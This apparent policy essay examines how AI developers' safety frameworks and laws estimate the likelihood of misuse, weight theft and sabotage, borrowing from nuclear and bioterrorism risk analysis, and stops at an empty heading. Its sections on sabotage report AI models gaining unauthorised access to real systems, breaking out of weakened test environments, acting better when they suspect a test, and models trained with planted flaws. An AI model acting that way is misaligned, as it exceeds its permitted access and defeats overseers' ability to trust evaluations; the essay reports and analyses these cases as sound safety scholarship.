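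A developer could use the trial to argue that the models of mid-2025 probably did not multiply such a novice's chances by more than about two and a half. This estimate covers eight weeks of work by someone who already has a laboratory and materials. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, because models and people's skill in using them keep improving. A safety case for a model released in late 2026 would need a new trial.

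The result also depends on what counts as success. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), about a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, defines real uplift as raising beginners' skills until they can do the work competently. Getting further without finishing would not qualify, although someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer instead of a bench. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. A safety case that cited only one of these trials could make the same generation of models look either nearly harmless or alarming.

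### The choice of attacker

The chance of success given an attempt depends on who makes the attempt. In the theft example, one change to the attacker raised it from 28% to 76%, and a developer who wants a low figure can assume a weak attacker. The biology trials studied beginners, but GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents also let experts test and refine far more designs than before. A trial on undergraduates provides no evidence about this effect on experts.

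One reply is to give a separate figure for each type of attacker, as the control room example does. Readers can then see which attackers the defence handles badly, although they still can't tell whether such attackers exist.

In Wyss's method, the analyst estimates how capable an attacker would have to be to succeed, instead of choosing an attacker and estimating the chance of success. The easiest attack that works might need two trained people and one employee's password, or it might need a large team with its own research laboratory. This difficulty is a property of the target, so it changes more slowly than attackers' intentions. A manager can then spend money on defending against the attacks that are both easy and very harmful.

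The manager still has to judge whether the easiest attack is hard enough to deter "the adversaries we are concerned about", in Wyss's words. That requires a view of which attackers exist and what they can do, but it is less ambitious than predicting how many attacks will happen each year. I think this is a real gain, though it only reduces the judgement of threat needed.

### Many attempts

A low conditional risk can add up to a high total. For model theft, one success may be enough, because a thief can publish the weights. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one theft grows like this:

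| Number of attempts | Each has a 28% chance | Each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 1% |
| 5 | 81% | 5% |
| 20 | More than 99% | 18% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 63% |

Real attempts aren't independent. A team that catches one thief may fix the weakness that thief used, which makes later attempts less likely to succeed. But a thief who fails may sell what they learned to another.

A developer can respond by making each attempt's chance of success so small that no plausible number of attempts matters, but this is difficult to demonstrate. Under Pickrell and colleagues' scoring formula, a defence has to defeat every one of 2,500 simulated attacks to score 99%, and every one of 250,000 to score 99.9%. Those scores would still be only as reliable as the simulation's assumptions about the attacker.

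The developer could also assume a deliberately high number of attempts, or use break-even analysis to find how many attempts would justify a better defence. Both methods bring a number of attempts back into the argument, although the developer doesn't have to present it as a forecast.

Even a good measurement of help per attempt doesn't translate directly into total risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future repeat of the 153-person trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They might have reasoned that novices cause only part of the danger. If novices accounted for a quarter of the original risk and the rest stayed the same, multiplying their share by five would double the total.

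### Attackers who respond to protection

Estimates conditional on an attempt assume that attackers behave the same way when the defence changes. Wyss considers a security method nearly useless if it ignores deterrence and attackers' tendency to switch targets. This is a serious criticism of using a fixed attack rate, but it applies equally to leaving the rate out.

Ignoring deterrence is usually the cautious choice for a developer's own safety case. If better alarms cut a thief's chance of success from 28% to 10% and also persuade half of would-be thieves not to try, the developer's risk falls by more than the conditional estimate implies. But when a new model attracts more attempts, as in the earlier uplift example, the conditional estimate can understate the risk.

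The public may see no benefit from deterrence if thieves go elsewhere. Suppose ten groups a year try to steal one company's model, each with a 28% chance of success, so the expected number of thefts is 2.8. The company improves its defences, and all ten groups switch to a competitor where the chance is 40%. The first company can publish a much better safety case, but the expected number of thefts has risen to 4. A regulator could notice the problem without knowing how many groups there are, by comparing how hard the easiest attack on each company is and starting with the weakest company.

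## What AI developers and AI laws require against misuse and theft

Each AI developer chooses which attacker to prepare for, which makes it harder to compare how well companies are protected against theft. The developer describes its choice in a safety framework, a public document that sets out which model abilities call for stronger protection and what that protection will be. Developers also publish system cards, which report the tests on each new model, and Anthropic has begun to publish a risk report every few months. These documents almost never give the probability of an attack. The European Union and three American states now regulate the same companies, and their laws don't require a probability either.

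### Protection that depends on what a model can do

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all base their safeguards on what a model can do. Under Anthropic's "if-then" principle, if a model could help somebody make a dangerous weapon, the company should add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. A developer can test a model's capabilities before anyone attacks, but not how many people want to attack. In the formula for expected harm, capability affects the chance of success and the damage, so a developer can apply this rule without knowing how often people will try to attack.

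Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds. For each one, Anthropic says a developer should be able to argue that particular people, or the AI, will not cause a catastrophe.

| What the model can do | Who must not become a serious danger | Recommended protection |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams | Safeguards that are hard to evade for long, and precautions against opportunistic theft |
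| Replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of that kind | Teams with millions of dollars and well-trained staff | The same to a higher standard, with security near RAND's level 4 |
| Sabotage important work, because people rely on it and give it wide access | The model itself | Restricted access, code review, monitoring |
| Automate AI research or speed it up dramatically | Any group of users, including leading states, and insiders up to the chief executive | Security near RAND's level 4 and strong controls on staff |

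For the two weapons thresholds, the developer has to argue that neither using the model nor stealing it will make these people "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. This uplift claim covers more than the chance of success per attempt, because a person can also become more likely to cause harm by deciding to try. Taken literally, it includes the extra attempts that a helpful assistant might inspire, which the uplift model described earlier leaves out. Anthropic doesn't define "significantly", so two readers could accept the same evidence and disagree about whether the claim holds.

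OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one. The framework is meant to prevent harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it includes no estimate of how likely that harm is. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. An estimate of the number of attackers wouldn't have resolved that doubt.

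Google DeepMind came closer to a risk calculation in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold for weapons of mass destruction if it gives attackers with low or medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm depends by definition on how often attackers try, but the company gives no figure for that rate.

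### From acceptable risk to a strong argument

Anthropic used to promise something closer to a risk limit. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) said the company would not train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures that kept risks "below acceptable levels". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic attached no number to "acceptable", so in practice it was promising to install the protections listed for each safety level.

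In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The demanding arguments in the table above are recommendations. Anthropic explains that if one developer paused, the least careful companies might set the pace. It expects to meet the recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage by the model, but says it cannot guarantee this. For weapons, the reason it gives is "continually adaptive attackers". It does not predict that it will meet the recommendations for new weapons, but promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, applied to more kinds of use. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

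The rewrite also dropped fixed lists of controls for future models, which Anthropic had come to think "overly rigid". Anthropic prefers to specify what a developer must argue and which attackers the argument must cover. This brings the policy closer to a safety case and further from the aviation rule about a five-second barrier, but it means somebody has to judge the argument. The company concedes that developers may differ greatly about what counts as a good argument, and thinks third parties should eventually decide. Until then, its chief executive and a designated officer decide whether its own risk assessment is adequate.

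### Which thieves a developer prepares for

For theft, developers use something much more like a design basis threat. In 2024, RAND defined five security levels for model weights, each based on the kind of attacker it should be likely to stop. The levels resemble those in IEC 62443, but RAND also specified each attacker's staff and budget.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
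| 2 | A professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state cyber organisation on an ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

At its lower security levels, RAND recommended the security any careful company has. At the middle levels, a developer keeps all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, reduces the number of staff who can access them and runs a programme against insider threats. At the top level, RAND recommended isolated networks and physical limits on how fast data can leave them, so that copying a very large file would take too long. Some of the top-level measures needed hardware that did not yet exist.

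These levels describe attackers' means, but not how many groups with those means want the weights. They are still widely used. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended level 2 for models past its weapons and cyberattack thresholds, level 3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and level 4 for models that can automate it. Anthropic cites level 4 in its July 2026 recommendations.

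Anthropic claims to meet its own ASL-3 standard for its models. Its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) lists planned controls that include approval by more than one person for any access to the weights, access that expires, and fake model weights that set off an alarm when opened. An inspector could check many of these controls, and the first is similar to the two-person rule for nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and RAND's level 3 cover different thieves. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state from the standard. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. A developer claiming RAND's level 3 would still have to consider a capable employee acting alone or for criminals.

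Anthropic gives two reasons in the policy's changelog, and both are judgements of likelihood. In its biological scenario, the danger comes from large numbers of people having access to an unguarded model, and Anthropic thinks a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to give them that access. It adds that only a few employees could steal the weights, too few to change the risk much.

The second reason depends on numbers more than it seems to. If 20 employees could copy the weights and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year (both figures are invented), the chance of a theft would be about 2% a year. Whether 2% is small depends on what the thief does next. Selling the weights to one rival company may hardly change the biological risk, but publishing them would give everyone the unguarded model at once, and the developer couldn't undo this the way it could fix a jailbreak.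 Anthropic's conclusion may still be right, but it depends on how often employees try to steal the weights and how likely a thief is to publish them, and the changelog doesn't estimate either.

The exclusion resembles the NRC's rule that a nuclear plant need not defend against an enemy state. The armed forces have accepted that responsibility for nuclear plants, but it is much less clear who protects a company's model weights from the thieves the company has decided not to stop.

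According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's weight security was still at ASL-3 in August 2026. This is consistent with the company's policy, since it judges that its models have not crossed the thresholds for which it recommends level 4. A mistake in that judgement of their capabilities would therefore also leave the weights with too little protection.

### Verdicts on misuse

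Developers' reports on individual models give verdicts in words. In September 2026 Anthropic judged in a system card that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. It held this judgement "with some uncertainty". Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two versions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the public version, Fable, has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while vetted organisations can apply for the less restricted Mythos.

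The evidence behind such verdicts is mostly conditional. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, which Mowshowitz published under the name thezvi, reports that teams testing the 5.2 models had 16 hours to work on tasks such as one involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the higher threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what result would have changed the verdict. A developer could address this without estimating how likely any attack is, by announcing before the test that, for example, a feasibility score of 6 would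 count as crossing the threshold.

Safeguards can also fail for reasons that no red team would find. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* traces the gap to a software setting meant for internal use. For eleven months, the setting switched off both the biology filters and the record of their alerts on the platforms where some 50,000 contractors rated the models' answers. Many of the firms that hired these contractors could not have screened out even an unsophisticated malicious applicant.

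Anthropic had a model reread all the exchanges. The model flagged 1,197, of which 757 came from the company's own staff and 378 from red-team exercises. Reviewers read the remaining 62 and found no clearly worrying misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served harmful purposes as well as harmless ones.

These data on attempts are unusually good because the total number of conversations is known, and about one outside conversation in every two million was flagged. They are still a poor guide to the public, because the contractors were doing paid work on a monitored platform, presumably did not know that the filters were off, and had little reason to plan a weapon there. Someone who did want a weapon could also have worded the questions so that the model rereading the conversations missed them.

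The company thinks the gap very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but it concluded that other gaps it doesn't know about are now more likely. It raised its rating of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible", and corrected its February rating to match. It did so because it had become less confident in its safeguards; its view of how many people want such weapons hadn't changed. The single rating covers uncertainty about both.

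Anthropic (2026) also reports on people it has caught misusing its models. In its September 2026 threat report, which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, it assesses how much AI helped each person in terms of speed, scale and depth. Any estimate of how often people attempt misuse would have to start from records like these, but Anthropic doesn't use them to estimate that rate in its risk verdicts.

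### Verdicts on sabotage, including by the model

A developer now also has to consider sabotage by a model that works inside the company and has access to its code and to the training of successor models. This is not one of the four deliberate acts, because no person needs to intend the harm, but the model is in much the same position as an insider. Anthropic has written its most formal argument about this danger.

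In the August 2026 report, as Mowshowitz recounts, the company defines this risk as the expected catastrophic harm that remains after its protections. It divides the risk into types by whether the misbehaviour is already known and whether it would show up in many situations or only rare ones. For each type, it considers the probability that the misbehaviour occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that nobody prevents. These are almost the same three factors as in the formula for terrorism risk.

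Anthropic then fills in the formula with words. Its *Risk Report* (2026) claims in its headings that unknown severe misbehaviour across many situations is "very unlikely", and that the company is "somewhat likely" to prevent the catastrophic harm if such misbehaviour exists. Two readers can accept both claims and arrive at very different estimates of the risk. Assume for simplicity that a model that misbehaves this way would always try to cause a catastrophe.

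| | Reads "very unlikely" as | Reads "somewhat likely" to be prevented as | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 5% | 60% | 2% |
| Reader B | 0.1% | 70% | 0.03% |

Reader A's risk is nearly 70 times reader B's, though neither has misread the claims. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic has no strict definitions of "very low", "low" and "medium", and calls the overall conclusion "kind of vibey". Anthropic wrote when it introduced these reports that they would "quantify risk" across all its deployed models. But it admits in the August report that it has no consensus on "a specific likelihood" for the dangers of automated AI research.

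Ratings in words are also easy to change. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had described alignment risk, the risk from the model's own misbehaviour, as "low" where the body said "very low". In July it rated Opus 5 partly by comparison with Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 notes that Fable 5 had posed very low risk, and that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying tendencies. A rating made this way depends on the earlier rating being right, and within weeks the company had raised its overall rating for this kind of risk to "low".

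The reason was a series of incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a contractor's test environment wrongly gave them internet access. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. All these models were running without their cyber safeguards for the tests.

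According to Mowshowitz, models had the unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs. Three break-ins in that many runs is a rate of about 1 in 47,000. A developer can calculate this rate because it can count the runs in which nothing happened. The rate is of little use for estimating the risk of planned sabotage, but being able to calculate it makes the objection about missing data weaker for a model than for a person. Anthropic found the incidents only when it searched its records after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems.

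Other figures come from tests that tempt models to misbehave. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports more than 1,800 scenarios in a purposely weakened test environment, most of which a model could solve only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the environment in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. These are conditional rates of misbehaviour, given both an opportunity and a reason. The improvement is large, but the new models also suspected more often than earlier ones that they were in a test, and they may have behaved better partly for that reason. Anthropic rated the risk from the 5.2 models as low. It had also described the risk as low before the improvement.

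The company's argument about people who sabotage a model is shorter. The August report makes one main claim on the subject, that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low. The term covers anyone who secretly trains a model to misbehave, whether an employee or an outsider who plants false training data. As Mowshowitz summarises it, part of the reasoning is that such a person would probably not want a catastrophe. He objects that somebody could plant a flaw for a modest purpose and cause much greater harm. The company's reasoning therefore relies partly on motive, which Wyss considers too changeable to support a long-term decision.

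In an earlier report, from February 2026, Anthropic called the risk from automated research "very low". METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported this claim. The reviewers did not need their own estimate of the risk to judge this, because a reader can find a gap in an argument without knowing the right answer.

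The conditions for such reviews are still weak. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR expects different terms in future. Under its current policy, Anthropic must commission a full outside review if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review of all or part of a report.

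### European law

The EU's AI Act defines risk as safety engineers do, by combining the probability of a harm with its severity. As Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has never published a method for calculating it, either in its original impact assessment or in its later guidelines, although the definition suggests that European law has chosen to estimate likelihood. The Act also protects fundamental rights such as dignity and a fair trial, and it is not obvious how to measure damage to those.

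The gap matters because companies do some of the classifying. A system on the Act's list of sensitive uses counts as high-risk, which brings many duties, unless its provider concludes that it poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", where a provider picks the method that gives the convenient answer. In a hypothetical case, a provider could correctly report that its system has a one in a million chance of helping a fraudster each time somebody uses it. That chance looks negligible, but if people used the system 50 million times a year, it would help about 50 fraudsters a year.

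They argue that the Act can be read as considering severity first and probability afterwards. This is similar to the approach in the British security principles for nuclear sites.

Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties. They must assess and reduce "systemic" (large-scale) risks and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the equipment it runs on. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how to comply, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed its chapter on safety and security.

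Signatories to the Code must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. They may express these estimates as a probability distribution or on a verbal scale, with terms such as "unlikely" and "high impact". They must also define in advance the tiers of risk they will accept. These tiers must refer to model capabilities but need not include risk estimates. A developer could therefore satisfy the Code with a capability threshold and a rating of "low", which is roughly what Anthropic already publishes.

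To guard against theft, a signatory to the Code sets a security goal that specifies which attackers its protections should stop. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects. The Code then lists protections, including background checks on staff who can reach the model weights. The requirement to cover insiders is a minimum standard of sorts, but the developer still decides how capable an insider to prepare for and whether to expect attacks by states.

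### American law

GovAI observes that developers' own frameworks served as a foundation for regulation, including the state laws in California and New York. This helps explain why those laws mostly require developers to have and publish a framework, and leave its contents largely to them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must explain how they assess catastrophic risk, what they do about it, and how they secure unreleased weights against theft or tampering by "internal or external parties". The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It sets no number for likelihood, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

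The California law covers insiders, but it only requires a developer to describe what it does about them. A company that excluded sophisticated insiders and said so clearly would appear to comply. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives published promises some force but may also encourage companies to promise less. Anthropic describes the safety goals in its current roadmap as public goals and not "hard commitments", and such goals would be difficult to enforce.

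New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. These reports could in time supply some of the missing data on attacks, although they will cover only the attempts that companies notice. Neither state sets a level of security that all developers must reach.

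Illinois goes further on checking with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. If the standard for the audit is the company's own framework, though, an auditor can establish whether the company followed the framework but not whether the framework is strong enough. The equivalent in nuclear security would be an inspector who checked a plant's guards against a threat description that the plant's owner had written.

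As of December 2026, none of the three main proposals in Congress has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies.

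Approval before release is the strongest of these ideas and the closest to how the NRC licenses a reactor, but it would still leave open what an applicant has to show. An official deciding whether a model is too dangerous would need a maximum risk, a list of required protections or a named attacker. Without one of these, the official would have to accept or reject the developer's choice.

### Borrowing from nuclear security

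RAND's security levels already provide most of what a nuclear-style rule for AI would need. The rule would also need an authority to assign a level to each developer, test its defences with mock attackers, and update the description of the attackers each level must withstand as real attackers improve. Like the NRC, the authority would judge how likely attacks are when it chose the level, so developers would not have to estimate an attack rate.

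The first obstacle is that foreign intelligence services are among the most likely thieves of model weights, so a rule that excluded enemy states, as the NRC's does, would miss much of the danger. The second is that the authority would have to reassign levels often, because a developer's models become more capable every few months, while a reactor holds roughly the same amount of dangerous material every year.

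A rule of this kind would also deal with theft better than misuse. A paying customer doesn't have to break in to use a model, and may do nothing wrong until the last question. A regulator could describe a standard misuser, such as a novice with $30,000 and two months, and have testers play the part, but the results would depend on how much the model helps as well as how well its defences work.

Nuclear security specialists and AI developers have had little contact so far. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, report on meetings between the two groups, in a project funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. The participants were concerned with the opposite problem, how nuclear sites should respond to attackers who use AI. They thought a model would help attackers most in choosing and planning an attack, by piecing together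 licence applications, court papers and satellite images that no human would have time to go through.

Lackner and Kara conclude that nuclear operators will have to bear most of the burden, because anyone can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public. They also warn that "a static, checklist approach" to nuclear security can't keep up with AI. Their doubt that fixed lists will keep working even at nuclear sites is a problem for applying nuclear rules to AI. The problem is smaller for a description of the attacker, which the authority can revise, than for a list of locks and cameras.

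The documents and laws in force or pending give numbers for the attacker's means or the size of the harm, but almost never for the chance of an attempt.

| Document | Deliberate act | Attacker named | Number or no number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy, July 2026 | Misuse | Individuals and small teams, then well-resourced teams, then states | No number |
| Anthropic's scaling policy, July 2026 | Theft | Opportunistic thieves now, states at higher thresholds; ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders | No attack rate; cites RAND's level 4 |
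| Anthropic's risk report, August 2026 | Sabotage by a person or by the model | Anyone who plants a flaw; the model itself | Likelihood in words |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Misuse | Novices with basic technical training, at the High threshold for biology | Size of harm only |
| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | Misuse and theft | Attackers with low or medium resources; thieves by RAND level | Security levels, no attack rate |
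| RAND's security levels, 2024 | Theft, including by insiders | Five attackers, from an amateur to a leading state | People, time and money, no attack rate |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Misuse, theft and insider acts | Outsiders not working for a state, insiders, others the developer expects | Probability required, but words will do |
| California's SB 53 | Misuse, theft and tampering | "Internal or external parties" | Size of harm only |
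| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Those in the developer's framework | Left largely to the developer | No required attack rate |
| Federal bills, December 2026 | Dangerous models in general | Not settled | Not settled |

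## Can the likelihood of deliberate attack be estimated?

The lack of records for acts such as model theft is one reason to leave out the attack rate. Critics of estimation also object that attackers respond to the defence and may know things that the analyst doesn't. This objection would apply even with perfect records.

### An attacker who does research

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, criticised the formula that American agencies used to decide which infrastructure to protect. Threat, vulnerability and consequence correspond to the attempt rate, chance of success and damage in the formula for expected harm.

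Multiplying the likelihood of an attack by its chance of success can mislead when the two depend on each other. Suppose, with invented figures, that thieves visit two warehouses equally often. The first always has a guard on duty, and 40% of break-ins there would succeed. At the second, the guard is away half the time. Break-ins would succeed 60% of the time when the guard is away and never when the guard is there, which averages to 30%. The formula therefore ranks the first warehouse as the greater risk. But if thieves watch the second warehouse and come only when the guard is away, 60% of their attempts there succeed, which makes it the greater risk.

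*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which the attacker does some research first. The attacker has the resources for only one of two plans. Both sides know that plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B a 60% chance, and that either would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which would cut the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, which would cut the deaths from either to 200,000.

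An analyst working from these figures expects the attacker to choose B, and protects heavily against B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, and then the attack goes ahead. Otherwise the attacker switches to A, which the defender has done nothing about. The expected deaths depend on what the attacker can find out:

| What the attacker can find out | Heavy protection against B | Light protection against both |
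|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The last row assumes that the attacker chooses A if both plans would work. A defender who doesn't know which row is true can keep expected deaths to at most 144,000 by protecting against both. Brown and Cox recommend this approach, called robust optimisation. The defender lists all the attack probabilities that fit what is known, then picks the defence with the least bad worst case, without needing a best guess.

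They also argue that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, because 28% of the time neither would work and no attack takes place. Their own figures contradict this, since an attacker who can research both plans succeeds 72% of the time and one who has to guess succeeds 60% of the time.

Publishing an estimate can also make it wrong. If a defender publishes a ranking of five attacks by likelihood, an attacker might avoid the top two because it expects them to be guarded, avoid the bottom two because they look too difficult, and choose the third. Keeping the ranking secret would solve this problem but not the one in the table.

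### When past attacks point the wrong way

In Brown and Cox's other main example, the defender knows only the totals from records of past attacks, but the attackers know which of their teams were elite.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 succeeded (50%) | 10 of 11 succeeded (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 succeeded (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeeded (10%) |
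| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 succeeded (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeeded (11%) |

In the bottom row, A looks four times as dangerous as B, so the defender strengthens its defences against A. The elite teams then switch to B, where they nearly always succeed. Both kinds of attacker were already about twice as likely to succeed with B, but the totals didn't show this because elite teams had almost always chosen A.

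This problem affects conditional estimates as well as attack rates. The defender correctly calculated the 46% and 11% chances of success given an attempt from a large number of attempts. These figures are misleading because they depend on who made each kind of attempt in the past. An AI developer whose logs show that most attempted break-ins through a supplier fail could make the same mistake if the few skilled groups have so far preferred another way in.

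### Can a probability allow for a clever attacker?

In 2010 Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the formula by arguing that every probability expresses what the analyst currently knows, whether it concerns a pump failure or a terrorist attack. Ezell later added that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know when they estimate the chance of an attack. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have.

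Ezell's side has a good answer in the two-plan example. The analyst needs to know only how likely the attacker is to be able to do the research, not what it will show. If the choice is between the first two rows of the table, light protection against both plans is better when that chance is above 62.5%, and heavy protection against B is better when it is below. A subjective probability can therefore represent an attacker who knows more than the defender, but not a possibility that the analyst never thought of, such as the existence of elite teams.

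Game-theoretic models calculate which attack a rational attacker would choose. In its 2008 review of the American bioterrorism assessment, a committee of the National Academies suggested a model in which the defender invests in protection, the attacker sees this and picks the best response, and the defender then uses what it bought to limit the damage. The probability of each attack is an output of the model.

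The modeller must still specify what the attacker wants and knows. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2008) objected that the committee's models assumed an attacker who always knew which choices would kill the most people, although the government's own models could not always predict this. DHS said that a proper version would need data on what terrorists believe an attack would do, and that no such data existed.

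Even a good model of how attackers choose targets doesn't show how many attackers there are. The objection that attackers adapt is also mainly about which targets they choose. If ten gangs abandon one company for another, both companies' estimates of attacks will be wrong, but an estimate of the industry's total will still be right. Adaptation changes the total when a new tool makes attacks easier or more profitable, which is what people fear from AI.

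### The American bioterrorism assessment

The largest attempt to estimate the probability of a deliberate act began after a 2004 presidential directive required DHS to assess biological threats every two years. According to the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, DHS borrowed its method from studies of reactor accidents.

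The 2006 version divided an attack into 17 stages. A terrorist group chooses one of four attack frequencies, one of eight kinds of target and one of 28 biological agents, then obtains, produces, transports and releases the agent, while the authorities have several chances to intervene. The first three choices give 896 combinations, and all 17 stages could give about a billion. Many paths end early, for example because the group fails to make the agent, so the number of scenarios for a single agent ranged from 1,184 to 192,928.

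Specialists estimated the probability of each outcome, given what had happened at earlier stages, and gave a spread of possible values for each probability. For every agent, a computer drew 500 sets of values from those spreads and combined each set with estimates of how many people would die.

DHS ranked the 28 agents by their share of total expected deaths, but didn't disclose the total. A reader could see that an agent with a share of 0.3 was three times as dangerous as one with 0.1, but not whether the two were expected to kill 300 and 100 people or 3 and 1. Specialists had estimated how often terrorists would attack, but nobody could work out the absolute risk from the published shares. A developer that reported its risks this way could not show that they were below any limit.

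The committee criticized the whole method. It wanted DHS to stop treating terrorists' decisions as random events with fixed probabilities. It called the stage on attack frequency "a distracting embellishment" and recommended removing it, along with a stage on repeated attacks, because a first attack would change every assumption in the model. It also found mathematical errors and a disease-spread model that needed data nobody had. The members agreed unanimously that DHS needed a better assessment, and advised against basing decisions on the existing one until DHS had corrected it.

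The committee accepted probabilities but thought DHS should ask its specialists for single probabilities instead of spreads, and use models of the attacker's decisions in addition to the event trees.

DHS answered that its specialists had discussed terrorists' aims before giving their estimates, so the probabilities already took account of an intelligent attacker. It said that the committee had found only one real mistake, which didn't affect the results, and that a simpler scoring method had confirmed 75% to 80% of the ranking. That agreement shows the ranking didn't depend heavily on the complicated model, but it could still be wrong, since both methods could share the same wrong assumptions. No record of biological attacks was long enough to check either method.

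The dispute between Ezell's group and Brown and Cox continued this argument and involved some of the same people. Brown had served on the committee. Ezell had polled risk analysts for DHS's rebuttal, and Steve Bennett, a co-author of the 2010 article, had managed the assessment. Another review, the National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), found the formula's categories of threat, vulnerability and consequence suitable for breaking risk into parts, but this didn't settle whether anyone could estimate them.

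### What the assessment changed

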